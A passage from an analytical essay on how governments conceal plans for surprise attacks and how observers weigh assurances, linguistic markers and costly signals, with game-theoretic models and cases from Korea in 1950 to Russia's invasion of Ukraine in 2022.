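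Researchers have also applied the scale to terrorism. In 2011 the psychologist Lucian Conway and colleagues compared statements by al-Qaeda and its Arabian branch with those of two radical Islamist groups that had similar aims but did not use terrorism. The violent groups scored lower. Since all four groups held extreme opinions, this suggests that the score is related to violence and not just to extreme opinions. However, the study compared groups with one another, and if a group always uses simple language, the score can't show when the group will act.

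Hand scoring is slow, so Conway's team later wrote a program that looks for words and phrases that tend to appear in complex passages. In 2014, Tetlock, Suedfeld and others argued that the concept does not reduce easily to vocabulary. The sentence "We have considered every alternative; however, there is only one" contains the right connectives but rejects every view except the speaker's. A program that counts connectives will score it too high, and we would expect such sentences from a government that has made up its mind. These errors matter less when a researcher averages thousands of paragraphs than when an analyst judges one speech.

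### Pronouns and profiles

James Pennebaker, a psychologist at the University of Texas, uses his own software to count the words in a text by category. The categories include pronouns, articles and other words that speakers choose without much thought. In *The Secret Life of Pronouns* (2011) he reported that President George W. Bush used "I" less often in the run-up to the 2003 invasion of Iraq. He argues that people use "I" when their attention is on themselves, and use it less when they are concentrating on a task or holding something back.

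Bush's case is a weak test of secrecy, because he had been threatening Iraq in public for months and Congress authorised the use of force in October 2002. At most, an Iraqi analyst might have inferred from the drop in his use of "I" that he had decided on war, which would have been useful when many people still thought he was bluffing. But a president's use of "I" also changes with the subject, the audience and how much of the text a speechwriter wrote, and a single case gives little idea how often it falls for those reasons.

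Researchers have not settled what a leader's use of "I" indicates. The political scientist Margaret Hermann's widely used method scores leaders on seven traits, including distrust, need for power and self-confidence. Leaders who use "I" and "my" to present themselves as the source of action or authority score higher on self-confidence. In Pennebaker's work, people of higher status tend to say "I" less. Both may be right about what they measured, since Hermann's coders look at the pronoun's role in the sentence and Pennebaker's program only counts it. But if a leader began saying "I" less, one analyst could conclude that he was losing confidence and another that he was planning something.

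Personality profiles have a different limitation, which is that they describe traits too stable to show when a leader will act. In 2018 the political scientists Stephen Dyson and Matthew Parent published a profile of the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, based on his public remarks. Their method measures how far a speaker's verbs describe cooperation or conflict. They found that his beliefs about politics were mostly ordinary for a world leader, with exceptions that included a preoccupation with control and unusual aggression on the subject of terrorism. They also saw him as an opportunist. That might help someone estimate the prior odds of an invasion, but the profile could not have identified February 2022 as the month of the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, because Putin was an opportunist throughout the decade before it.

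### What an alarm would be worth

Suppose researchers perfected one of these markers, so that it appeared before 90% of attacks and in 20% of crises that ended peacefully. Suppose also that attacks followed 1% of crises. These figures are illustrative and rather generous. In a thousand crises there would be 10 attacks, and the marker would appear before 9 of them. It would also appear in 198 of the 990 peaceful crises. An attack would follow 9 of the 207 alarms, or about 4%.

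The likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.2, or 4.5, which is better than most single pieces of evidence an analyst sees. But attacks are so rare that, for half the alarms to be correct, the marker would have to appear in fewer than 1% of peaceful crises. Its absence would be more comforting, since only 1 of the 793 crises without an alarm would end in attack. However, the chance of attack was already just 1 in 100, and the one missed attack could be the one the attacker had disguised best.

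Repeated scoring makes false alarms more likely. If an analyst tests a rival's speeches every week during a crisis that stays peaceful, and each test has a 20% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm within ten weeks is 89%, assuming the weeks are independent. The government would soon dismiss the alarms, as Israel had come to dismiss Sadat's threats by the autumn of 1973.

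Such markers can still be useful. If attacks followed 20% of crises, as they might when one side had already massed its army on the border, the same marker would be right 53% of the time. It could also strengthen other evidence. Combined with the hurried evacuation of Soviet families from Egypt and Syria, for which a ratio of 50 was assumed earlier, the marker would raise a 1% chance of attack to about 69%, provided that the two were independent. A 4% chance may be enough to justify a small step, such as asking for another satellite pass or reading the transcripts again. It would not justify calling up the reserves 23 times for each real attack, unless mobilising cost very little or a surprise would be catastrophic.

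### When the speakers know

These methods all assume that leaders do not try to influence the result. The instructions for scoring integrative complexity have been in print since 1992, and a speechwriter who read them could raise a score in an afternoon by adding a paragraph on the other side's legitimate concerns. Putting "I" back into a speech is even easier. Language models make both the scoring and the rewriting easier. Markers that are this easy to fake are no better evidence of a leader's intentions than the promises they were supposed to check.

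Leaders probably find it harder to control their language in unscripted answers than in speeches, and a leader concentrating on sounding thoughtful may slip in other ways. But leaders can also avoid unscripted questions or send a spokesman who does not know about the planned attack, as Tokyo and Cairo did with their diplomats.

Whaley considered the same difficulty with an older technique, the study of enemy propaganda for early signs of changes in policy. British and American analysts used it during the Second World War, and he thought it worked very well. A government that knew about it could plant false signs, but he expected this to be rare. Soviet leaders used their newspapers to tell officials what the policy was, so repeatedly printing things they did not mean would have confused those officials. The BBC would have lost its reputation for accuracy. Yet Goebbels used the German press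 and radio for at least two big deceptions, in 1941 and 1942, and one group of Allied analysts was still unsure afterwards whether these were tricks. An attacker needs the false signal only once, in the few weeks before the war, when losing credibility afterwards matters least.

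## Theories of why false assurances are given and believed

The wartime analysts of German propaganda trusted the newspapers because they thought the regime could not easily fake them. In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), the American political scientist Robert Jervis examined why observers trust some of what a rival says and does, and how a rival that understands their reasons can exploit that trust.

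### Signals and indices

Jervis called a statement or act a signal if its meaning depends on a shared understanding, as with a diplomatic note or a treaty. A signal is only as reliable as the sender's willingness to stand by it. An index is something the observer believes is tied to the rival's real abilities or plans. According to *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics*, a profile in an American political science journal, Jervis thought that states could send signals easily, whereas indices were too difficult, or too much a part of the actor, to fake.

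A costly signal such as giving up forces can serve as an index, but so can an intercepted telegram that took little effort to write. Its reader trusts it because the writer did not expect him to see it. The Americans were right to rely on the Japanese cables they decrypted in 1941.

An index becomes less reliable once the rival knows somebody is watching it. Goebbels faked one in June 1941 by having the police seize his own article, because foreign journalists assumed that a government suppresses only what is true. Hitler's planners knew that foreign officers watched for mobilisation, so they arranged to attack Poland without waiting for it. The most useful indices are therefore those that the rival does not know about or would find too damaging to fake. Many people also treat a long record of kept promises as an index, on the assumption that a dishonest government would have given itself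 away by now.

### Saving a reputation for the largest stakes

In *The Rational Timing of Surprise* (1979), Robert Axelrod asked when a state should use a means of surprise, such as a broken code, a double agent or a routine that its rival has come to expect, given that using it usually reveals it. During the Second World War the British controlled Germany's spies in Britain and let them send much true information so that Berlin would keep believing them. The British used much of that trust in June 1944, when one of the agents, Juan Pujol, told the Germans three days after the Normandy landings that the main attack was still to come.

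Axelrod illustrated the choice with a die. The averages he gives fit a game in which the player has one means of surprise. On each roll he may use it, win twice the number shown in dollars, and stop. Or he may keep it, pay the number shown, and roll again. The payment stands for what a state loses by letting an opportunity pass. The best policy is to set a threshold and use the surprise on the first roll that reaches it.

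| Spend on the first roll of at least | Average result |
|---|---|
| 1 | $7.00 |
| 2 | $7.80 |
| 3 | $8.25 |
| 4 | $8.00 |
| 5 | $6.00 |
| 6 | –$3.00 |

With a threshold of three, the player wins $9 on average, because the rolls from three to six average 4.5. He also passes up an average of half a roll, at $1.50 a roll, which costs him 75 cents. If he holds out for a six, he wins $12 but first passes up an average of five rolls, at an average of $3 each, so he loses money on average.

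Thirty-five years later, Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, adapted the model to secret flaws in a rival's computers. They describe a resource by two probabilities. Its stealth, S, is the chance that it will still work next year if its owner uses it now. Its persistence, P, is the chance that it will still work if its owner leaves it alone. If w is the value today of a dollar next year, T is the threshold, Pr is the chance that the stakes reach T, and G is the average gain when they do, the resource is worth

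V = Pr × G / [1 − wP + Pr × w(P − S)]

Axelrod and Iliev conclude that an owner should be patient when stealth is low, when persistence is high, and when large stakes are rare.

A reputation for honesty meets all three conditions. A government that lies about a war loses its reputation at once, one that tells the truth can keep it indefinitely, and few events matter as much as a war. With rough values of 0 for S, 1 for P and 0.9 for w, a government facing stakes equally likely to be anything from 1 to 6 should lie only when the stakes are 5 or 6. If the six possible stakes instead double from 1 up to 32, it should lie only when they are 32.

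A government that never lies and one that is waiting for an occasion worth 32 behave identically on every smaller occasion. Twelve kept promises about fishing rights and border posts therefore have a likelihood ratio of 1 and are no evidence of which kind of government made them. If the twelve occasions had been a random draw, the opportunist would have got through them all without lying only 11% of the time, and the record would have been good evidence. An observer who relies on a rival's record should check how much the rival could have gained by lying on each occasion. Germany observed its 1934 declaration with Poland for five years, during most of which it was too weak to profit from breaking it.

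Axelrod assumes that the stakes arrive by chance, regardless of what the player does. An attacker can choose the day of the war, so a real government may not have to wait long for high stakes. Hitler, however, was not patient. He used up his credibility on Austria and Czechoslovakia, and by August 1939 the British no longer believed him.

Axelrod concluded that leaders may be too confident that they can predict a rival just when the stakes become large. He thought better means of observation may also increase the scope for deception, presumably because people rely more on what they can see. The sociologist Erving Goffman had suggested trusting nothing when the stakes are high enough, but Axelrod thought a government has to trust something. He suggested treaties that are carried out in stages with roughly even stakes, so that cheating is never worth the loss for either side. Israel withdrew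 from Sinai in stages over three years after its 1979 treaty with Egypt.

### When talk can inform

Axelrod's government has credibility that it can use up, but the theory of cheap talk deals with a speaker who has none and whose listener knows what the speaker wants. Suppose that a government can say that it wants peace or say nothing, and that its neighbour will mobilise if it thinks an attack likely enough. A peaceful government and an attacker would both prefer that the neighbour did not mobilise. If the neighbour found the statement reassuring, any attacker that had kept quiet would do better to make it. Attackers would go on switching until they made it as often as peaceful governments did. The statement would then have a likelihood ratio of 1, and a neighbour who understood this would learn nothing from it.

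Governments keep giving such assurances anyway, because once everybody expects one, silence is alarming. The argument also depends on the listener recognizing the speaker's incentives. Chamberlain did not recognize Hitler's in 1938, so the theory explains why assurances should not persuade people better than it explains why they do.

Listeners can learn from what a speaker tells them when both want some of the same things. In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel proved that when lying carries no direct penalty, messages can be more precise the closer the two parties' interests are, and can convey nothing once those interests are too far apart. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to notify each other of long-range missile tests, and each could generally believe the other's notices because neither wanted a test to be mistaken for an attack. If one of them had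 been planning a first strike, it could have used a notice to pass off the launch as a test.

Threats can also convey information, even when they are only words. According to Robert Trager, in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, a state that makes a threat over one dispute risks the whole relationship, since the other state may turn hostile on other matters too. A state that cares little about the dispute will not take that risk, so the threat is evidence of resolve. Trager's *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy* extends the analysis to a state with two demands. The information its threats convey depends on whether the other side seems likely to concede one demand, both or neither.

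Trager's argument does not apply well to assurances, because nobody breaks off relations with a government for promising peace. The exception is a promise that angers a third party, as Sadat's offer to go to Jerusalem angered Syria.

### Why states misrepresent themselves

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the American political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when war destroys things they could have shared. Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 100, the stronger would win a war 60% of the time, and fighting would cost each of them 10. The stronger state can expect 50 from a war and the weaker 30. Any settlement that gives the stronger between 50 and 70 is better for both than war.

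Fearon thought states may miss a settlement they would both prefer to war because each knows its own strength and determination better than the other does, and has a reason to misrepresent them. A state that seems stronger gets a larger share, so it exaggerates, and its rival discounts its claims even when they are true. Fearon noted that a state may also hide its strength or its willingness to fight, because revealing them could ruin a first strike or make it look like the aggressor.

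Reassurance can also fail when nobody is lying. If the stronger state would win 75% of the time by attacking first but only 50% if attacked, it will not settle for less than 65% of what is in dispute. Its rival, which could get 40% by striking first, will not let it have more than 60%. No settlement satisfies both. Each could sincerely say that it would prefer peace, and each would still be wise to attack first. Thomas Schelling worked on a related problem at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), he considered whether two rational players could reason their way into war, each fearing what the other feared.

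### China's entry into Korea

The North Korean army collapsed after American troops landed behind it at Inchon in September 1950, and Washington had to decide whether to follow it across the 38th parallel into the North. On 3 October the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, told the Indian ambassador that China would intervene if American troops crossed. The warning was true, but the Americans dismissed it. Slantchev (2010) points out in *Feigning Weakness* that the message came through a channel they distrusted, and that China had taken none of the steps that would have made it convincing, such as sending large forces across the border, preparing Beijing for air raids or mobilising its economy. On 15 October General Douglas MacArthur assured President Truman that if the Chinese tried to intervene "there would be the greatest slaughter".

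Chinese troops began crossing the Yalu river four days later. They moved along mountain roads and hid by day, and their officers could shoot any man who moved when an aircraft was overhead. The troops fought some sharp battles at the end of October and then broke off contact. In late November, MacArthur's headquarters estimated that at most about 70,000 Chinese were in Korea, facing more than 440,000 troops under his command, but the actual number of Chinese was over 300,000. On 24 November, MacArthur launched what he expected to be the final offensive, and a Chinese counterattack defeated it.

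Schelling found it hard to explain why China hid its army. If China wanted to keep the Americans away from its border, it should have shown its army, because a visible army might have stopped them without a fight. Slantchev argues that a strong state in a crisis has two incompatible aims. It wants its rival to think it strong, so that the rival will concede more, but if war follows anyway, it wants the rival to have thought it weak and come unprepared.

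In his model, one state demands a share of a prize, and its rival can accept, fight unarmed, or arm and then fight. The following figures are illustrative but meet his conditions. The prize is worth 100, war costs each side 5, and arming costs the rival another 10. A strong state wins 90% of the time against an unarmed rival and 70% against an armed one, while a weak state wins 30% and 25% of the time, respectively. Arming is therefore worthwhile only against a strong state. The rival initially thinks the two types are equally likely. A weak state always demands 55, while a strong state can choose between two demands.

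| | Demands 85 | Demands 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the rival refuses | 75% | 50% |
| Does the rival arm before fighting? | Yes | No |
| Strong state's result if the rival accepts | 85 | 55 |
| Strong state's result if there is a war | 65 | 85 |
| Strong state's average result | 70 | 70 |

The bold demand proves that the state is strong, because a weak state would lose too much in the wars that demand provoked. A strong state that makes the modest demand gives up 30 in bargaining in exchange for better prospects in war. The two demands yield the same on average, so the strong state is willing to make either, and in this example it makes the modest one half the time. It cannot always make the modest demand, because the rival would then expect this and arm.

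In this example, a rival that sees a modest demand correctly lowers its estimate of the chance that it faces a strong state from 50% to 33%, which is too low to justify arming. But a third of the wars it then fights are against a strong enemy for which it has not prepared. Slantchev (2008) gives an example with the same pattern, using an earlier version of the model in which both sides are unsure about each other. The rival refuses the bold demand 70% of the time and the modest one 27% of the time, and the strong state gets about 50% more from a war after the modest demand than after the bold one.

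Slantchev concludes that feints become rarer as the damage from being caught unprepared grows, because the potential victim arms on weaker suspicion. They become more common as arming becomes more expensive, which may be why Israel, whose mobilisations were costly, was a good target in 1973. He also thinks democracies are at a disadvantage because open debate reveals whether their leaders mean to fight. Israel hid its intentions in June 1967, though, so the disadvantage is not absolute.

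A state that hides its strength loses a source of information. MacArthur's advance would ordinarily have been evidence that the Americans had good reason to be confident, but the Chinese could not read it that way because their own concealment had caused the confidence.

Slantchev admits that his account is heavily simplified and leaves out the domestic politics of both countries. He says that by November the Chinese may have been unable to prevent the war. The historian Chen Jian argues that Mao was eager to fight for reasons of his own. If so, China gave up no leverage by hiding its army, and there is no puzzle to explain. Slantchev rejects Chen's view. China also had a simpler reason to hide its army, since American aircraft would have bombed any force they saw, but this fits Slantchev's model, in which making a threat credible also helps the enemy prepare.

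The model implies, oddly, that a promise of peace can be evidence that an attack is coming. A government that is using its army to extort concessions needs its victim to be frightened, so it has less reason to promise peace than either a peaceful government or one that has already decided to attack. Suppose that in July 1990 an observer gave a 5% chance that Iraq's deployment near Kuwait was harmless, 75% that it was meant for extortion and 20% that it was meant for invasion. Suppose also that 90% of harmless governments, 30% of extortionists and 80% of invaders would give an assurance. Saddam Hussein's promise should then have raised the observer's estimate of the chance of invasion from 20% to 37%. But he promised only not to attack while talks continued, and an extortionist could promise that and still keep its victim frightened. If 60% of extortionists would do so, the estimate still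 rises, but only to 24%.

These models assume that surprise is worth having. Helfstein (2011), in *Backfire*, compared centrally planned surprise attacks between 1950 and 1990 and found that they usually caught the victim unprepared but rarely achieved the attacker's wider aims. The victims fought back, and the wars were no less deadly. Whaley's casualty figures are consistent with this, because they describe the battles and not what followed them. Helfstein's findings suggest that leaders who give up bargaining power for surprise may often make a bad trade, as Saddam did. Sadat, who wanted negotiations more than territory, did better than most.

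### Costly reassurance

Fearon and Slantchev mainly studied states that want to look strong. Andrew Kydd's *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) examines the opposite problem of how a peaceful state can prove that it is peaceful. The state has to make a gesture large enough that an aggressor would not copy it, but small enough that a peaceful state would risk it before knowing whether the other side is honest.

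A simplified calculation shows how narrow the range of convincing gestures can be. Suppose that being trusted is worth 10 to either kind of state, and that an aggressor loses four times as much as a peaceful state by giving up a given force, because it needs the force for its attack. If the peaceful state's loss is below 2.5, aggressors will imitate the gesture. If it is above 10, even a peaceful state will not make the gesture. A gesture between those limits is evidence of peaceful intent. But being trusted may be worth 60 to an aggressor planning a surprise attack. The peaceful state's loss would then have to exceed 15 to deter imitation, and no peaceful state would accept that. Peaceful intent may thus be hardest to prove when a war would be most profitable, which fits Axelrod's warning about large stakes.

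Kydd's main case was Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader. In December 1988 Gorbachev announced at the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 men whatever the West did. The units he promised to withdraw from Eastern Europe included six tank divisions and troops equipped to force river crossings, which an army would have needed to invade West Germany.

Even so, the administration of President George H. W. Bush spent its first months reviewing whether Gorbachev could be trusted, and some of its members suspected that he wanted to divide the Western alliance. Gorbachev's cuts were reversible in principle, and the Soviet economy badly needed the money, so a sceptic could argue that a Soviet leader who had not given up his ambitions would have made the same cuts to buy time. That argument became untenable in 1989, when Moscow let the communist governments of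 Eastern Europe fall.

### How leaders and intelligence services judge

Kydd's advice to a peaceful state works only if the other side reads the gesture correctly. In *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), Keren Yarhi-Milo used archives to find out what governments had relied on when they judged a rival's intentions. She studied how Britain judged Germany in the 1930s, and how the Carter administration and the second-term Reagan administration judged the Soviet Union.

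She found that leaders relied on their own theories and on vivid personal impressions, especially from meetings, while intelligence services relied on the size and make-up of the rival's forces. Leaders noticed some costly acts and ignored others. Chamberlain trusted his reading of Hitler's face. Reagan grew to trust Gorbachev over several summits, while American intelligence agencies continued to focus on the number of Soviet missiles. Carter's two main foreign policy advisers, Cyrus Vance and Zbigniew Brzezinski, saw the same Soviet interventions in Africa and drew opposite conclusions. Carter said that the invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 had changed his opinion of the Soviet leaders more drastically than anything earlier in his presidency.

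An attacker can exploit each habit. Personal impressions are easy to manipulate, particularly through an envoy who believes what he is saying. Weapons inventories are much harder to fake, but they show only capability, and a growing number of tanks is consistent with several intentions. The sample is also small, covering three governments, all of them democracies facing a great power. It is unclear whether Stalin, who read raw reports himself and was deeply suspicious of others, would fit the pattern.

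In *The Price of Peace* (2020), Joshua Kertzer, Brian Rathbun and Nina Srinivasan Rathbun tested how people interpret costly signals. They ran two survey experiments with members of the American public about the 2015 nuclear agreement, in which Iran accepted limits and inspections. Those who became more trusting after learning of Iran's concessions were mostly people who least needed reassurance, while the most suspicious hardly changed their views. The costly signal therefore widened the gap between the two groups, although signalling models imply that it should narrow it.

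The odds rule shows how this can happen. Suppose a trusting person puts the chance that a rival is hostile at 10% and thinks a peaceful state is six times as likely as a hostile one to make a certain concession. When the rival makes it, his estimate falls to about 2%. A suspicious person starts at 70% and thinks a hostile state is 0.9 times as likely as a peaceful one to make the concession, so his estimate falls only to 68%. The gap between them grows from 60 points to 66. If the suspicious person had also thought the concession six times as likely from a peaceful state, his estimate would have fallen to 28%, and the gap would have shrunk to 26 points.

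The arithmetic does not show that the suspicious person is wrong, since he may have good reasons to think that a hostile state would sign to escape sanctions. But it would be irrational to judge how much a country gives up by making a concession according to whether one likes that country. The three researchers think that their subjects did something like this, and call it motivated scepticism. A reader can guard against it by deciding, before the rival acts, which concessions would count as evidence and how much.

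Ordinary citizens do not run foreign policy, so it matters whether politicians behave the same way. In a study published in 2018, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Jonathan Renshon presented a hypothetical crisis to current and former members of Israel's parliament. Public threats and military mobilisation both made the politicians think the other side was more determined. The size of the effect depended on the politicians' general outlook on foreign policy, not on their military or political experience. The study concerned threats, and politicians might judge assurances differently, but it gives no reason to expect experienced people to read signals neutrally.

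### Do leaders lie to each other?

In *Why Leaders Lie* (2011), the political scientist John Mearsheimer reported finding surprisingly few cases of leaders lying to other states. He thought they lied more often to their own citizens. Governments distrust each other on matters of survival, so lies between them seldom work, whereas citizens tend to believe their leaders. One of his examples is the 2003 Iraq War. Saddam Hussein truthfully denied having weapons of mass destruction, while American officials misled their public about how strong the evidence was.

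Mearsheimer distinguishes lying from concealment (keeping quiet) and spinning (arranging facts to one's advantage). Under these definitions, several famous deceptions were not mainly lies. China mostly concealed its army in 1950, Dayan's remarks to reporters two days before Israel attacked in June 1967 were closer to spin, and Egypt relied largely on routine. Others were plainly lies, including Göring's word of honour to the Czechoslovak minister, Hitler's denial of April 1939 and Andropov's explanation of the fresh Soviet troops entering Hungary. Some lies also worked better than we would expect from Mearsheimer's explanation. Kuwait's rulers distrusted Saddam but still took his promise seriously.

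A list of surprise attacks cannot disprove Mearsheimer's claim that governments rarely lie to each other, because it leaves out the thousands of ordinary exchanges in which they told the truth. He may well be right. Axelrod's model suggests that such lies would be rare, because a sensible government saves them for the occasions that matter.

But a threatened government needs a different figure from Mearsheimer's estimate of how often leaders lie to each other. In the earlier illustration of a thousand crises, more than 95% of the assurances were true, yet 80% of the attackers had given one. Studying only the attacks would therefore suggest that leaders usually lie to each other, although the full set of assurances would suggest that they seldom do.

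## Russia's denials over Ukraine and Hamas's show of calm, 2014 to 2023

Mearsheimer thought governments seldom lie to each other because other governments seldom believe them. In March 2014 the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, denied that his soldiers had taken over Crimea, a Ukrainian peninsula where Russia leased a naval base. Few governments believed him, but the denial still helped him.

### Crimea

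In February 2014 mass protests in Kyiv drove out Ukraine's president, Viktor Yanukovych, whom Moscow had supported. Within days, armed men in green uniforms without badges seized Crimea's parliament and surrounded the Ukrainian bases there. On 4 March a reporter asked Putin whether the men were Russian soldiers. According to the Kremlin's transcript, *Vladimir Putin answered journalists' questions on the situation in Ukraine* (2014), he replied that they were "local self-defence units" and that anyone could buy such a uniform in a shop. He also said that Russia had not trained them and that he was not considering letting Crimea join Russia.

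Russia annexed Crimea two weeks later. On 17 April Putin said on television that "behind the local defense forces were our soldiers", as DW's *Moscow interference 'nonsense'* (2014) reported. In the same broadcast he called it nonsense that Russian special forces were in eastern Ukraine, where gunmen had just seized public buildings in at least ten cities. In a documentary the next year, he dated his decision on Crimea to the night of 22–23 February 2014, according to DW's *Putin reveals details of Crimea operation* (2015). That was nine days before he denied considering annexation. Because he was celebrating a success by then, he may, like Sadat, have made his plans sound firmer than they had been. But he also said he had ordered in special forces, marines and paratroopers, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Putin says he was prepared to raise nuclear alert during Crimea crisis* reports,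 so he knew whose soldiers they were.

Russia's denial cannot have fooled the Ukrainian soldiers watching these men through the fence. It probably helped Putin by giving foreign governments and Ukraine's days-old government a reason to hesitate over what to call the operation. He needed them to hesitate for only about two weeks. That August, Russian regular troops helped defeat the Ukrainian army at Ilovaisk, in the east, and Moscow denied that too. So by 2021, anyone judging a Russian denial had good reason to treat it as almost no evidence either way.

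### Troop numbers and denials, 2021 to 2022

In April 2021 Russia massed troops near Ukraine, called the deployment an exercise and then announced that the troops were going home, though they left much of their equipment behind. Many observers concluded that the next build-up would also be a bluff, just as many Israelis had come to dismiss Sadat's threats. In July Putin published an essay arguing that Russians and Ukrainians were one people. Researchers writing in The Conversation found that Russian officials had been accusing Ukraine of sympathy with fascism since 2008, and had made similar accusations against Georgia before Russia invaded it that year.

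The troops returned in the autumn, and Russia continued its denials as the number of troops grew. The counts below come from different sources and are only roughly comparable. The first is from OPB's *Path to war in Ukraine was laid in months of plans, warnings* (2022).

| Date | What Russian officials said | Troops near Ukraine |
|---|---|---|
| 12 November 2021 | Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that Russia threatened nobody | About 90,000 |
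| 10 January 2022 | A deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, told the Americans in Geneva that Russia had no plans to attack | About 100,000 |
| 15 February | The defence ministry said that some units were going back to base | About 130,000 |
| 20 February | The ambassador in Washington said that there were no invasion plans | 169,000 to 190,000, in an American estimate that included separatist forces |

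On 17 December Russia published two draft treaties, one with the United States and one with NATO. They would have barred Ukraine from ever joining NATO and required the alliance to withdraw its forces from the countries that had joined since 1997. Six days later Putin said that he wanted guarantees immediately and that his actions would not depend on how the talks went. NATO was certain to refuse, which suggests that he wanted a refusal to point to, as the Nuremberg prosecutors thought Germany had wanted from Poland, though negotiators often open with demands they do not expect to win. The American reply in late January was a better test of his intentions. It offered talks on missiles and military exercises, which a government using its army to extract concessions might have accepted, but Russia showed little interest.

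The French president, Emmanuel Macron, spent about five hours with Putin in Moscow on 7 February and told reporters the next day that he had secured an assurance that there would be no escalation. Peskov promptly denied that they had made a deal and said that France did not lead NATO. Even in Macron's account, the assurance left Putin free to claim later that Ukraine had escalated first, which he did within two weeks.

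### The withdrawal of 15 February

When Russia's defence ministry announced the withdrawal, it did not say how many units were leaving or how far they would go. Reuters' *Russia says it pulled back some troops, Ukraine and West want proof* (2022) reports that the German chancellor, Olaf Scholz, who was in the Kremlin that day, called it a good sign. The British prime minister, Boris Johnson, was more cautious.

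Satellite photographs from the American company Maxar let anyone check Russia's assurances. Photographs from 13 and 14 February showed newly arrived attack helicopters and ground units leaving their garrisons in convoy, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Continued to Mass Troops Near Ukraine Over the Weekend* (2022). Janes (2022), a defence publisher, found that a Russian army's camp at Yelnya had been emptying since early February, but saw no sign that its troops had returned to their permanent bases. A camp empties after a withdrawal but also just before an attack, so it mattered where the soldiers went next. The Polish institute OSW, in *Russia mock de-escalation around Ukraine* (2022), reported columns moving directly towards the border. It also noted that most of the exercises on Russian soil were unannounced readiness checks with no published end date, so nobody could point out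 that they had overrun.

Radio Svoboda reported that Russia had built a pontoon bridge in Belarus. It also quoted the British defence secretary, Ben Wallace, as saying that up to 7,000 more troops had arrived in two days. According to VOA, the bridge crossed the Pripyat river, which runs towards Kyiv.

The announcement and the photographs together were much stronger evidence than either the announcement or the earlier denials. As an illustration, an observer might think attack and bluff equally likely, and expect 40% of bluffers and 20% of attackers to announce a withdrawal at such a moment. The announcement alone would then cut the chance of attack from 50% to 33%, and Scholz's reaction would be right. But a government that is tired of bluffing has no reason to lie about leaving. If only 10% of the bluffers who announced a withdrawal would go on adding troops, compared with 90% of the attackers,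 the appearance of extra troops would raise the chance of attack to 82%.

Russia's exercise in Belarus was due to end on 20 February, but that day the Belarusian government announced that the Russian troops would stay. On the 21st Putin recognised the two separatist republics in eastern Ukraine as independent. His forces invaded from the north, east and south on the 24th.

### Who expected the attack

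In October 2021, American officials began to expect a large attack. According to US officials, their agencies had penetrated Russia's political and military leadership. The Intercept (2022) quotes former intelligence officers who doubted that anyone was listening to Putin himself and thought the agencies had more likely intercepted messages among the growing number of people preparing the operation. Russia could not bring in 150,000 soldiers without telling many officials something. The Americans and British also watched for things that a bluffing army would hardly need, such as blood supplies near the border.

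American officials still believed in December that Putin had not made a final decision, and President Joe Biden first said on 18 February that he was convinced Putin had made one. The British government and the Baltic states largely agreed with the Americans, while other allies remained unpersuaded, according to LRT's *'Only Brits and Balts were onboard'* (2022), a Lithuanian summary of a *Washington Post* investigation.

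| Government | What it expected | Its main reason |
|---|---|---|
| United States and Britain | A full invasion, including an attack on Kyiv | Intelligence from inside the Russian state, and the kinds of supplies Russia was moving |
| France | Pressure, or an attack at some later date | Conquering Ukraine would cost Russia too much |
| Germany | Russia was ready, but no order had been given | No proof of a decision, and hope for the talks |
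| Ukraine | Heavier fighting in the east | Eight years of war there, and difficult ground north of Kyiv |

The French saw the same troops, but General Thierry Burkhard, chief of the defence staff, said afterwards that his services thought conquest would have "a monstrous cost" and that the Russians had other options. They were right about the cost, but changed their minds about the likelihood of an attack only on the last evening before the invasion, when allies showed them more intelligence. Bruno Kahl, the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service, said in late January that Russia had not yet decided whether to attack. He arrived in Kyiv for talks on the evening of 23 February and had to leave by road the next day, a drive of some forty hours.

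Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had more to lose than his allies from preparing openly. He feared that talk of war would ruin the economy and make people flee the country, which the Russians could then exploit. An adviser close to him thought until the last moment that Putin was bluffing. Zelensky's commander-in-chief, Valery Zaluzhny, pressed for faster mobilisation, but politics held him back. Ukrainian officers took the Russian forces north of Kyiv for a diversion, and when the attack came, the defenders there were outnumbered by about twelve to one. Ukraine had access to American intelligence, since the two countries' services had worked together for nearly a decade (Jones 2026, *Out of the Shadows*), but its leaders interpreted the Russian build-up differently.

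None of these governments seems to have relied much on Putin's word. His denials were useful because they matched what the French, the Germans and Zelensky already believed for other reasons. They also misled Russians. The Moscow Times' *Why Experts Believed an Armed Conflict With Ukraine Would Never Happen* (2022) reports that experts in Russia laughed off talk of an invasion as hostile propaganda. Members of the Russian government and armed forces were also unprepared, and some soldiers had packed dress uniforms for a victory parade. Putin's secrecy may have harmed his army more than his denials helped it.

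The Americans were badly wrong about how the war would go. CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine War* describes leading experts' judgements of the two armies as wildly at odds with reality. US officials thought Kyiv might fall within days and reportedly offered to evacuate Zelensky. Overestimating Russia may have helped them predict the invasion, since it's easier to believe that a leader will start a war if you think he will win it quickly.

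### Publishing the intelligence

In the autumn the Americans began to share what they knew, first with allies and then with the public. In early December *The Washington Post* reported an American estimate that Russia was planning an offensive with about 175,000 troops in 100 battalion groups. RUSI's *Ukraine and Intelligence Prebuttal* cites this as one of the clearest early warnings. In January the British named a Ukrainian politician whom Moscow was considering as head of a puppet government. On 3 February the Americans said that Russia was preparing to film a faked Ukrainian attack as a pretext for war. A reporter pressed the State Department's spokesman for evidence, but he did not provide any.

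Dylan and Maguire (2022), in *The Ukraine War*, describe two aims of publishing intelligence before the invasion: to warn of Russian intentions and to try to deter Russia from invading. They see this as a large step in a long evolution that includes the photographs of Soviet missiles the United States showed the United Nations in 1962. Unlike a promise of peace, a published warning carries risks for the publisher, who may lose the source and will look foolish within weeks if the attack does not come. But allies who remembered the American claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003 could reasonably ask for more than a spokesman's word. Commercial satellite photographs could confirm where the troops were, but not what Putin meant to do with them.

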